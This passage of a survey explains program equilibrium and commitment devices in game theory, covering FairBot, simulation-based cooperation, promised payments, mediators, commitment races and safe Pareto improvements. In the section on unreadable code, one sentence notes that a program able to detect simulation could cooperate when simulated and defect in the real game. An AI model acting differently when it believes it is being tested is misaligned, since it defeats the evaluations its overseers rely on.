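At the next level, agent 1 can respond to each of agent 2's four strategies, which gives it sixteen possible rules. Suppose it chooses "cooperate if agent 2 imitates, and otherwise defect".

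| Agent 2's strategy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate regardless | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |
| Defect regardless | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| Imitate | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| Do the opposite | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |

Agent 2 does best by imitating. Agent 1 can't gain by changing its rule either, because an imitator would match its defection and leave it with a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one at every higher level. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since neither agent gains by cooperating with a partner that always defects.

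The hierarchy doesn't explain how the agents decide which level to play at, or which agent imitates and which adopts the more complicated rule. In *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976), Howard called his solution "descriptive, not normative".

### Comparing two texts

A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traced this double role to von Neumann and used it to define conditional strategies without a hierarchy. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the original idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard, a different Howard.

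Each agent submits a program that takes the text of the other agent's program as input and outputs either an action or a probability for each action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each wants the other to open theirs while keeping their own private, so the base game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programmers cooperate and each gets a payoff of 2.

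If agent 2 submits any other program, agent 1's program detects the difference and defects. Agent 2 then gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Since no other program can earn agent 2 more than 1, it has no reason to deviate. The same is true of agent 1.

The program compares two texts instead of predicting what the other will do, so it avoids the circularity of "I will cooperate if you will". Tennenholtz also restricts the agents to a simple programming language without loops, which guarantees that every program finishes.

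Two agents that both submit "always defect" are still in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against "always defect". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) stresses that mutual defection remains a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma but is no longer the only one.

### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz went on to prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Let vᵢ be the lowest payoff to which the other agents can hold agent i when agent i responds as well as it can:

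vᵢ = the minimum, over the others' strategies, of the most that agent i can get against them.

By the theorem, a combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium exactly when every agent i gets at least vᵢ and some combination of strategies produces those payoffs, with any randomisation independent across agents.

To construct such an equilibrium, every agent submits the same program, which lists an agreed strategy for each agent and a way to punish each possible deviator. The program compares its own text with the others. If they all match, it plays the agreed strategy. If agent i's text differs, it plays its part in holding agent i down to vᵢ. An agent that deviates alone therefore gets at most vᵢ, which is no more than it would have got by complying. When there are two agents, no equilibrium can give either of them less than vᵢ, because each can secure that much by submitting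 a program that plays its safest strategy regardless of the other's text.

In the prisoner's dilemma, vᵢ is 1 for both agents. The theorem allows equal cooperation, but also an equilibrium in which agent 1 always cooperates and agent 2 cooperates only 60% of the time. Agent 1 then averages 1.2 and agent 2 averages 2.4. Agent 1 may find this unfair, but any other program would earn it at most 1.

In the two-site example, each foundation can guarantee itself 1 by keeping all its resources, and its partner can prevent it from getting more by doing the same. The equilibrium outcomes therefore fill the whole region between (1, 1) and the arc U₁² + U₂² = 4, including its boundary. Tennenholtz's theorem is about games with finitely many actions, but the same construction works here. An equal split is an equilibrium and gives each agent 1.41. Giving 74% of all resources to project 1 is also an equilibrium,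 with 1.72 for agent 1 and 1.02 for agent 2. The agents could also submit programs that each give away only 5%. Both would get about 1.20, and neither could improve on this wasteful outcome by changing its own program.

The theorem does little to decide between the bargaining rules. With agent 2's utility in doubled units, the utilitarian agreement gives agent 1 only 0.89, so it can't be an equilibrium, but the agreements selected by the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules can all be equilibria. The model predicted (1, 1) when the agents had no protocols, but now that they can choose any program, it predicts only that the outcome will be somewhere in the region.

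Matching programs also make disagreement more damaging. The foundations lost almost nothing when one gave 60% to project 1 at its site and the other gave 50%. But if they write those shares into programs that require an exact match, the texts differ, so both foundations keep everything and the whole surplus is lost. Some theorists therefore look for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the agents' programs that leave nobody worse off however the original conflict would have ended.

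### Commitment devices and shared lotteries

Tennenholtz's theorem omits some attractive outcomes because it assumes that agents randomise independently. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents can each fight or relinquish.

| | Agent 2 fights | Agent 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Agent 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If each agent fights with probability p, independently of the other, each gets an average of 2p² + 10p(1 − p). This average is highest at p = 5/8, where it is 3.125. A shared coin toss that decides who fights and who relinquishes would give each agent an average of 5.

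Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem that includes such lotteries. Their agents choose commitment devices instead of programs. A device is anything that selects an agent's action in response to the other agent's device, such as a lawyer with instructions, a contract or a newspaper advertisement. For any finite two-agent game, they construct a single set of devices under which every lottery over outcomes that gives each agent at least vᵢ is an equilibrium.

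Each device in this construction consists of a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices propose the same lottery, they add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the result to draw an outcome. Suppose both propose that agent 1 fights if the result is below 0.5 and agent 2 fights otherwise. If their numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so agent 1 fights. An agent that picks its number at random makes every result equally likely, whatever number the other picks, so the other agent cannot bias the draw. If the proposals differ, both agents take their fallback actions. With "fight" as the fallback, an agent that rejects the proposed lottery gets a payoff of at most 2.

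The theorem depends on what is in the set of devices, and Kalai and colleagues impose several requirements on it.

A device must respond to the other device, not to the action that the other device produces. Suppose two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. But both retailers could keep a promise to match the price printed in the competitor's advertisement, because the printed price is fixed in advance.

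Commitment must also be voluntary. Each agent can still play the base game without a commitment device, and the other agent's device can't react to which action it has privately chosen. In one of the paper's examples, each spouse in a divorcing couple can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The payoffs are the same as with the mediator described earlier. A flexible lawyer treats a spouse without a lawyer the same way whether that spouse intends to cooperate or to be aggressive.

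The construction also doesn't let devices react to each other's fallback actions. In a variant of the fighting game, an agent can punish its partner only by choosing at random between two styles of fighting. If the partner's device could react to the style chosen as the fallback, the partner could make the best reply and escape the punishment.

The exact theorem usually requires infinitely many devices, because there are infinitely many lotteries to propose. A finite set can approximate the result if the lotteries use only probabilities that are multiples of 1/n, and a larger n makes the approximation as close as desired. For games with rational payoffs, a finite set can cover every outcome exactly only if the region of permitted payoffs is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Even the prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, since its region has corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1),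 (2, 2) and (1, 2.5).

When the available programs can support every outcome, agents have difficulty choosing among them. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a very large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking to each other. An informal conversation might help, but agents with conflicting ideas of fairness could spend it arguing.

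A designer could restrict which commitment devices are available. Kalai and colleagues suggest that one might want devices that support only Pareto-optimal outcomes, or only fair ones. Xiong (2018) claims in *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this with Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem. This would eliminate wasteful equilibria like the one where each foundation gives away only 5%, but it wouldn't determine which point on the arc the foundations should choose. A designer who excluded all but one point would be making that choice for them.

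### Programs that prove things about each other

Exact matching is fragile even when both agents want to cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that somebody from a different community writes a slightly different version of the matching program. The two versions defect against each other, even if they differ only by an extra space. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs also defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

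An agent would do better to respond to what the other program does than to how it is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program called FairBot to do this. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard axiom system, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

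When FairBot plays against itself, each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on whether the other finds a proof. This looks like the earlier difficulty with two constrained maximisers, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that the two copies cooperate.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Löb's theorem states that if the axiom system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", it also proves P. FairBot's code guarantees the condition, because if P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Therefore P has a proof, and both copies find it and cooperate.

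By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P. To show this, one can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "S has a proof". Together with S, this yields a proof of P, and by the condition of the theorem, P is then true. This argument shows that if S has a proof, P is true, which is equivalent to S, so it is also a proof of S. Since S has a proof, P is true. Every step can take place inside the system, so the system proves P.

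FairBot is also safe from exploitation if the axiom system proves only true statements, an assumption that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states explicitly. FairBot can't find a proof that a defector will cooperate, so a defector gets only 1 against it, while a program that cooperates gets at most 2. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium.

Small changes to such a program can have surprising effects. For example, suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it looks more cooperative than FairBot because it cooperates by default. If P is now the statement "this program defects against itself", the code again guarantees that if P has a proof, then P is true, so P follows by Löb's theorem.

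Like constrained maximisers, FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, whereas Barász and colleagues' PrudentBot exploits them. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, so it behaves much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

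The further proof needs a slightly stronger axiom system. To show that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot must rule out a proof that the defector cooperates. Such a proof would exist if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom for this test.

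A program that searches every possible proof may never finish. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem addresses this problem. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), two copies of a FairBot that only considers proofs up to length k cooperate once k is large enough, and computers have now checked the proof of this kind of cooperation. Critch also shows that cooperation generally extends to pairs of different programs if both follow a certain fairness principle, so the agents don't have to agree on the same program text.

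Proofs are still a demanding requirement. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Programs that run each other

An agent could run the other agent's program to see what it does, which requires no proofs. But if each program begins by simulating the other, neither ever finishes.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program acts against it and copies the result. When two copies of this program meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated copy cooperates unconditionally, and every copy above it in the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 0.05, a program triggers a chain of 19 simulations on average.

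Suppose an agent instead submits a program that cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the deviating agent averages

1 − q + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 0.5, this average rises with q, so the agent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets only 1.1. Oesterheld's program gets 0.95 against this defector, slightly less than FairBot's 1, because it sometimes cooperates without first simulating its opponent.

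Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. His program instead copies the move its partner makes in a simulation. The same method can turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that play those games once.

For the foundations, such a program could give away the agreed share outright with probability ε. Otherwise, it would simulate the other foundation's program and give the share only if that program did. The less an agent gains from the agreement, the smaller its partner's ε must be. Under an equal split, a foundation that secretly kept everything would gain 0.29 from its own site but lose 0.71 from the other's whenever its partner detected this, so the agreement is stable if ε is below about 0.59. If 74% of all resources go to project 1, agent 2 would gain 0.49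 by keeping everything and lose 0.51 on detection, so ε must be below about 0.04.

If three agents use this method and each program simulates both of the others, each simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations can grow exponentially. Cooper and colleagues show that with a small ε the process may never end. When ε is 0.05, the probability that it ends is at most about 5%.

Each program begins by randomly drawing its own step in an imaginary repeated game. A program on the fourth step, for example, simulates all the programs on the first three steps by feeding them random numbers that place them there. A program on the first step simulates no other programs, so the process always ends. A program has no information about how many steps come after its own, so it can't determine whether it is inside a simulation. The programs must also store and reuse results, because otherwise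 the expected running time can still be infinite.

This design supports every lottery over outcomes that gives each agent strictly more than vᵢ, but only if the programs can all read the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show why shared random numbers are needed, using an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two pirates can run off with 14 each, leaving nothing for anyone else. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do so, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a pirate from running off.

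Suppose all three programs normally cooperate, and pirate 1 changes its program so that it runs off with probability 3/4. In the worst case for pirate 1, each of the others independently notices with probability 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by running off, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Either way it does better than by cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Shared random numbers would let the other two pirates detect and punish the deviation together.

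Cooper and colleagues prove that a broad class of simulation-based programs cannot make the pirates cooperate fully without shared randomness. Exactly which outcomes such programs can support remains an open question. But if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's action, simulation without shared randomness supports every outcome that independent strategies can produce and that gives each agent more than vᵢ. The two-site example has this form, because U₁ = √x₁ + √(1 − x₂). If the foundations choose their shares from a finite list, such as whole percentages, they can use simulation to reach any combination of those shares that gives both more than 1.

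### What if agents cannot read each other's code?

People can't inspect each other's source code, and a company may refuse to publish its own. This is a serious objection to the literal model, but it is weaker for some agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that firms and countries, which may have to deliberate in public before they act, may be more transparent than individuals. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, transparent institutions, and people's prompts to language models as possible "programs".

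Simulation also requires less access than proof, since an agent can run a program without understanding it. But the agent must have the program that its partner will use in the real game. A program that could detect that it was being simulated might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Sometimes only one side needs to be transparent. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, agent 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to agent 2. If agent 1 sends the money, it doubles to $6, and agent 2 can keep all of it or return $4. Agent 1's program runs agent 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if agent 2's program returns $4 both times. Agent 2 then does best by submitting a program that always returns the $4, which leaves it with $2, and this program doesn't have to examine agent 1's.

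A single test would not be enough. Agent 2 could submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. It would pass one test with probability 3/4 and average $3 when it passes, so it would average $2.25 overall. With two tests, it would pass with probability 9/16 and average about $1.69 overall.

Transparency can also be noisy. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree on a program that cooperates only if it recognises the other's program as the agreed one. It detects a substitute with probability d but mistakenly rejects a genuine copy with probability f, independently for each agent. An agent that submits the agreed program averages 2 − f. An agent that substitutes "always defect" averages 3 − 2d. Submitting the agreed program is at least as good if

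d ≥ (1 + f)/2.

If f is 0.1, each program needs to detect only 55% of substitutes. With no false alarms, the threshold is 50%, the same as in Capraro and Halpern's model of translucent players when the partner is sure to cooperate. The requirement is stricter when cooperation creates less value. With f still at 0.1, if an agent gives up 1 to give the other only 1.2, the detection rate must be at least 85%. These calculations assume a fixed d, but an agent that wants to defect has a reason to write a program that is hard to recognise.

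Kalai and colleagues leave open what agents can achieve with devices that are only partly observable. They report that earlier work on delegation reached conflicting conclusions. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hiring a representative whose instructions nobody else can see could not really change a game's equilibria, but Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that even unobserved delegation can change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

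Agents may also show each other their commitments while keeping other information private. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must both go there to dig it up. Each lives at a different one of these places and knows only whether the treasure is there. Without communication, they can find it at most two-thirds of the time. But each can choose between a "stubborn" device, which commits them to stay at home, and a "flexible" one, which commits them to go to their partner's home if the partner is stubborn and to the third place if the partner is also flexible. If each chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their home, they always meet at the treasure.

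*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the folk theorem to agents who commit after learning their private information. They can reach every feasible outcome that gives each agent at least its guaranteed payoff and gives none a reason to misrepresent what it knows. The second condition can rule out efficient outcomes. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that agents can reach more outcomes if each can also promise to reveal its information on condition that the other does the same. In some of its examples, this lets agents reach efficient outcomes that they could not reach by revealing information unconditionally.

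## Can more ways to commit leave agents worse off?

Gaining options can leave a group of agents worse off, because each agent's new options change what the others have reason to do, whereas a single decision-maker never loses by gaining an option it can ignore. The folk theorems for programs and commitment devices show that both good and bad outcomes are possible, so they don't show whether agents benefit from having more ways to commit. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that a simple kind of commitment, a binding promise to pay another agent, can make outcomes worse.

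### Promises of payment

The model has two stages. First, each agent announces how much it will pay every other agent for each combination of actions in the base game. Everyone sees the announcements, and a court or some other authority enforces them. The agents then choose their actions. Payments transfer utility between agents without loss, and all agents know all the payoffs.

Many economists would expect an efficient result here, one with the highest possible total payoff. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people who affect one another will agree to contracts that produce an efficient result. For example, if your action is worth 3 to me and costs you 2, I can pay you 2 or a little more to take it.

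In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two agents each decide whether to contribute one unit to a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3. Contributing costs the contributor 5.

| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 withholds** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 if the other contributes. When both contribute, the payments cancel and each agent still gets 2. An agent that withholds while the other contributes gets 4 but must pay 2, which leaves it with the same 2 it would get by contributing.

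| With promises of 2 | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 withholds** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Contributing is now weakly dominant for both agents, as Coase would have predicted. But each agent also chooses what to promise, and these promises are not in equilibrium. If agent 2 still promises 2, agent 1 can do better by promising agent 2 a payment of 1.1 for each unit that *either* of them contributes.

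| With agent 1's new promise | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Agent 1 withholds** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The important change is that agent 1 would have to hand back 1.1 of the 2 that agent 2 still pays for its contribution. The remaining 0.9 is not enough to make contributing worthwhile, so agent 1 has in effect committed itself to withholding. Agent 2 would lose 1 by contributing alone, but the 1.1 it gets for doing so covers the loss. In the only equilibrium, agent 2 contributes and agent 1 withholds, so agent 1 gets 2.9 and the total falls from 4 to 3.

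Earlier economists, beginning with Joel Guttman in 1978, had found that promises of this kind lead to efficiency. Their models let agents promise payments only for what others did, so agent 1's new promise was not in their protocol set. That promise is not exotic, since a donor who offers to match "any contributions" promises more than one who offers to match only other people's.

### How much can an agent get by promising alone?

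Jackson and Wilkie explain the result using an agent's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it were the only one allowed to promise payments. In the public good example, either agent could pay the other just over 1 to contribute alone, so each has a solo payoff of 3.

With two agents, any equilibrium with definite promises must give each agent at least its solo payoff. This is because an agent can always cancel the other's promise by promising the same amount back, and then add the promise it would have made on its own. Here the solo payoffs add up to 6, but the agents can get at most 4 in total. So in equilibrium they must choose their promises at random, and Jackson and Wilkie report that every equilibrium is inefficient.

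Agents do better in other prisoner's dilemmas. In the one from the earlier examples, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. An agent could pay its partner just over 1 to cooperate and then defect, but it would end up with just under 2, no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. Under Jackson and Wilkie's full condition, which also accounts for the payments needed to sustain an outcome, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome. The same applies to the two foundations if they choose only between keeping everything and splitting equally, and can pay each other in utility. The public good differs because contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1 if the other withholds but by 2 if the other contributes, so a lone contribution can be bought for less than a joint one.

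Promised payments can also disrupt a game that had an efficient equilibrium to begin with.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without payments, the agents can settle on (2, 2), where neither gains by changing its action. With payments, agent 1 can promise agent 2 a payment of 3 if agent 1 plays anything except Middle, and 0.1 if agent 2 plays Centre. Middle is then agent 1's dominant action, and agent 2 plays Centre to collect the 0.1, which leaves agent 1 with 2.9. Agent 2 could make the corresponding promise, so the solo payoffs again add up to 6 and the agents can no longer settle on (2, 2).

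A promise to pay can be useful even if the payment is never made. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 promises agent 2 a payment of 2 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A. Agent 2 then gets 2 from choosing A whatever agent 1 does, and at most 1 from choosing B. Both choose A, and agent 1 never has to pay. In this game, only the better equilibrium remains once agents can promise payments.

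An outcome that is efficient for the agents may also be bad for everyone else. Jackson and Wilkie show that two firms competing on price can use promised payments to sustain the monopoly price. Each firm promises that if it undercuts this price, it will pay the other half the monopoly profit. Two firms competing on quantity cannot sustain the monopoly outcome this way. If the price starts at a and falls by 1 with each unit sold, the monopoly profit is a²/4, but each firm's solo payoff is at least a²/5, so the monopoly profit is too small to give both firms their solo payoffs.

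### Two agents or more?

With three or more agents, by contrast, every Nash equilibrium of the base game remains possible, as does any outcome that leaves every agent at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium.

With three or more agents, one agent's commitment is harder for another to undo. Suppose agent 1 promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if agent 1 takes a certain action. With two agents, agent 2 can cancel the promise by offering M back, but with three, agent 2 would have to offer 2M while receiving only M. Even a third party with no stake in the game is enough, since it can hold deposits that the others lose if they break their word. The two contributors to the public good could reach (2, 2) by adding such a party. But mutual withholding is still an equilibrium with three agents, so an efficient outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Jackson and Wilkie note that if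 all the agents but one could act as a group, they could cancel the remaining agent's promises, and the problem would return.

In this model, any agent can impose a promise on another. In *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2016), agents instead negotiate contracts that need the consent of those involved. With two agents, all equilibria that the paper calls "consistent" are efficient. With more than two, if agents may stay out of the negotiations, all consistent equilibria are inefficient in some situations.

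An agent can gain by staying out of a contract and free-riding on the others' contributions. Suppose three agents can each give up 2 to provide a unit that gives every agent, including the contributor, 1.5. If all three contribute, each gains 2.5. If one stays out, the other two still benefit from a contract with each other, because each unit takes 2 from its contributor and gives the pair 3 in total. They gain 1 each, while the agent that stays out gains 3. Each agent would therefore like to be the one that stays out. The other two have a reason to stay together, because if one of them also left, the last would contribute nothing.

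Adding agents helps in Jackson and Wilkie's model and hurts in Ellingsen and Paltseva's, so the effect of contracts depends heavily on who can bind whom. Timing may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argue that letting agents make offers in turn would change little as long as each could respond to the others, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers preserve more efficiency "of a certain type" than simultaneous ones. Jackson and Wilkie suggest shrinking the protocol set by having agents sign a joint contract that invalidates all other contracts between them, so that later promises can't undermine it.

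### Why a mediator is different

A mediator commits only the agents that delegate to it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises the general theory, which Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed. Agents delegate by sending the mediator a message. The mediator has a fixed plan for each group of agents that might delegate, and it can coordinate their actions, for instance by tossing one coin for all of them. An agent cannot delegate and then act differently. A "minimal" mediator accepts only one message, "act for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that it can support any outcome that a more elaborate mediator can.

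They also showed that in any symmetric game, some mediator can make the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. In the public good example, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can do this by contributing only if both agents delegate, because an agent that doesn't delegate gets at most 0 instead of 2. Unlike promised payments, this mediator doesn't let either agent unilaterally change the other's incentives.

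The agents can reach (2, 2) with a mediator, but not if they can also promise payments. Suppose agent 1 promises 1.1 for each unit that either agent contributes, directly or through the mediator. Agent 1 would then lose 0.2 by joining the mediator's plan, so it withholds its contribution, and agent 2 does best to contribute alone.

Mediators can do harm too if their plans are bad. Suppose two firms each earn 2 by leaving each other alone, but either can start a price war that leaves both with 0. A mediator starts a war half the time if both firms delegate to it, and always if only one does. If both delegate, each earns 1 on average, and neither can gain by acting on its own instead. They would have earned twice as much without the mediator. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because an agent that delegates does at least as well as it would by acting on its own. The mediator in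 this example meets that condition, but only because it punishes any firm that doesn't delegate. A mediator's value therefore depends on whether it is benevolent, as Ivanov and colleagues assume, or whether the agents can coordinate on ignoring it.

A designer has to worry about groups of agents refusing together, as well as single agents refusing alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in plans that no group could gain by leaving. This is a much stronger requirement, and it is hard to check because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

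### Choosing what happens if talks fail

John Nash's original bargaining model takes the disagreement point as given. In 1953 he published a version in which agents choose it. Each agent first commits to a threat, an action it will take if they don't agree. The agents then bargain, and the payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point for the Nash rule.

Suppose two agents can share a total of 10 in any way they like. If the threats would give them d₁ and d₂, the Nash rule gives them equal gains over those amounts, so

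U₁ = (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Agent 1 benefits if its threat lowers d₂ by more than it lowers d₁. A costly attack can therefore be a good threat.

In this example, each agent gets 2 if talks fail peacefully, and an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and its target's by 5. Each cell of the table shows the agreement, then the payoffs if talks fail.

| | Agent 2 makes no threat | Agent 2 threatens an attack |
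|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 makes no threat** | 5, 5 (or 2, 2) | 3, 7 (or −3, 1) |
| **Agent 1 threatens an attack** | 7, 3 (or 1, −3) | 5, 5 (or −4, −4) |

Threatening adds 2 to an agent's share whatever the other does, so it is the dominant strategy. If both threaten, their threats cancel out and they agree on the same equal split they could have had without them. In Nash's model agents always reach agreement, so the threats leave neither worse off. But if talks fail even a tenth of the time, each agent averages 4.1 with threats and 4.7 without them, so both would prefer that neither could commit to an attack.

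These threats only work if agents must carry them out. Once talks have failed, attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and brings it no benefit, so an agent that could reconsider would not attack.

### Commitment races

Nash's agents choose their threats at the same time and still reach an agreement. They can do much worse if each can commit to a demand before hearing from the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that some agents will want to commit as early as possible, but that committing too soon can be disastrous. The agents at risk are "consequentialists" in the narrow sense that they choose actions entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone else maliciously limited those options.

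Suppose each agent can either commit early to demanding 9 of the same 10 units or wait. An agent that waits and then faces a demand for 9 does best to accept 1, since it gets nothing if it refuses.

| | Agent 2 commits early | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 commits early** | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each commits early with probability 0.8. Each agent's expected payoff is then 1.8, whether it commits early (0.2 × 9) or waits (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). Their commitments clash 64% of the time. If neither could commit early, each would get 5.

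An agent that commits early also does so knowing little about its partner. If it waits, it can learn what the partner wants, what the partner will tolerate, and what the partner has already committed to. But this knowledge also makes the agent easier to exploit, so each agent has a reason to commit before it knows much.

An agent could protect itself by refusing to reward opportunistic commitments. If agent 2 will always turn down 1 out of 10 when agent 1 has committed to demanding 9, agent 1 gains nothing from that commitment. Agent 2 is then not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. But the refusal is also a commitment and, like Gauthier's narrow compliance, it can fail when the partner has a different standard of fairness.

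A mandatory delay might help. Agents could announce commitments that don't yet bind them, see what others announce, and then decide whether to confirm. But they may race to commit to a policy for the confirmation stage. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other until it has committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

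### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't reliably prevent incompatible demands may still be able to make them less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this, called a safe Pareto improvement. In their model, principals (the agents whose interests are at stake) send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that, however they would have played under the original instructions, every principal does at least as well as before, and some principal does better in at least one case.

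In the demand game, two principals want the same territory. Each principal's representative can demand it or refrain, and can come armed or unarmed.

| | Armed, demands | Armed, refrains | Unarmed, demands | Unarmed, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed, demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
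| **Unarmed, refrains** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Coming unarmed is strictly dominated, since "armed, refrains" gives a higher payoff than either unarmed option whatever the other side does. So both representatives will come armed. They may fight or one may give way, and the principals can't reliably predict which.

The principals can instead instruct their representatives to come unarmed but to behave as if the payoffs were those of the armed game. Each representative then faces the same decision as before, so it should demand in exactly the cases where it would have demanded when armed. If both demand, the principals get (1, 1) instead of (−5, −5). Otherwise, they get what they would have got anyway.

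The two sides don't need to know how likely a fight was to change their instructions. But each must be able to rely on the other to change too, because an unarmed representative loses 5 to an armed one. Conditional programs are one way to make the change mutual.

The argument also depends on two assumptions about behaviour. First, removing strictly dominated actions does not change how the representatives play. Second, the representatives play two games in corresponding ways if the games have no dominated actions and are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the utilities. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally and develops safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards.

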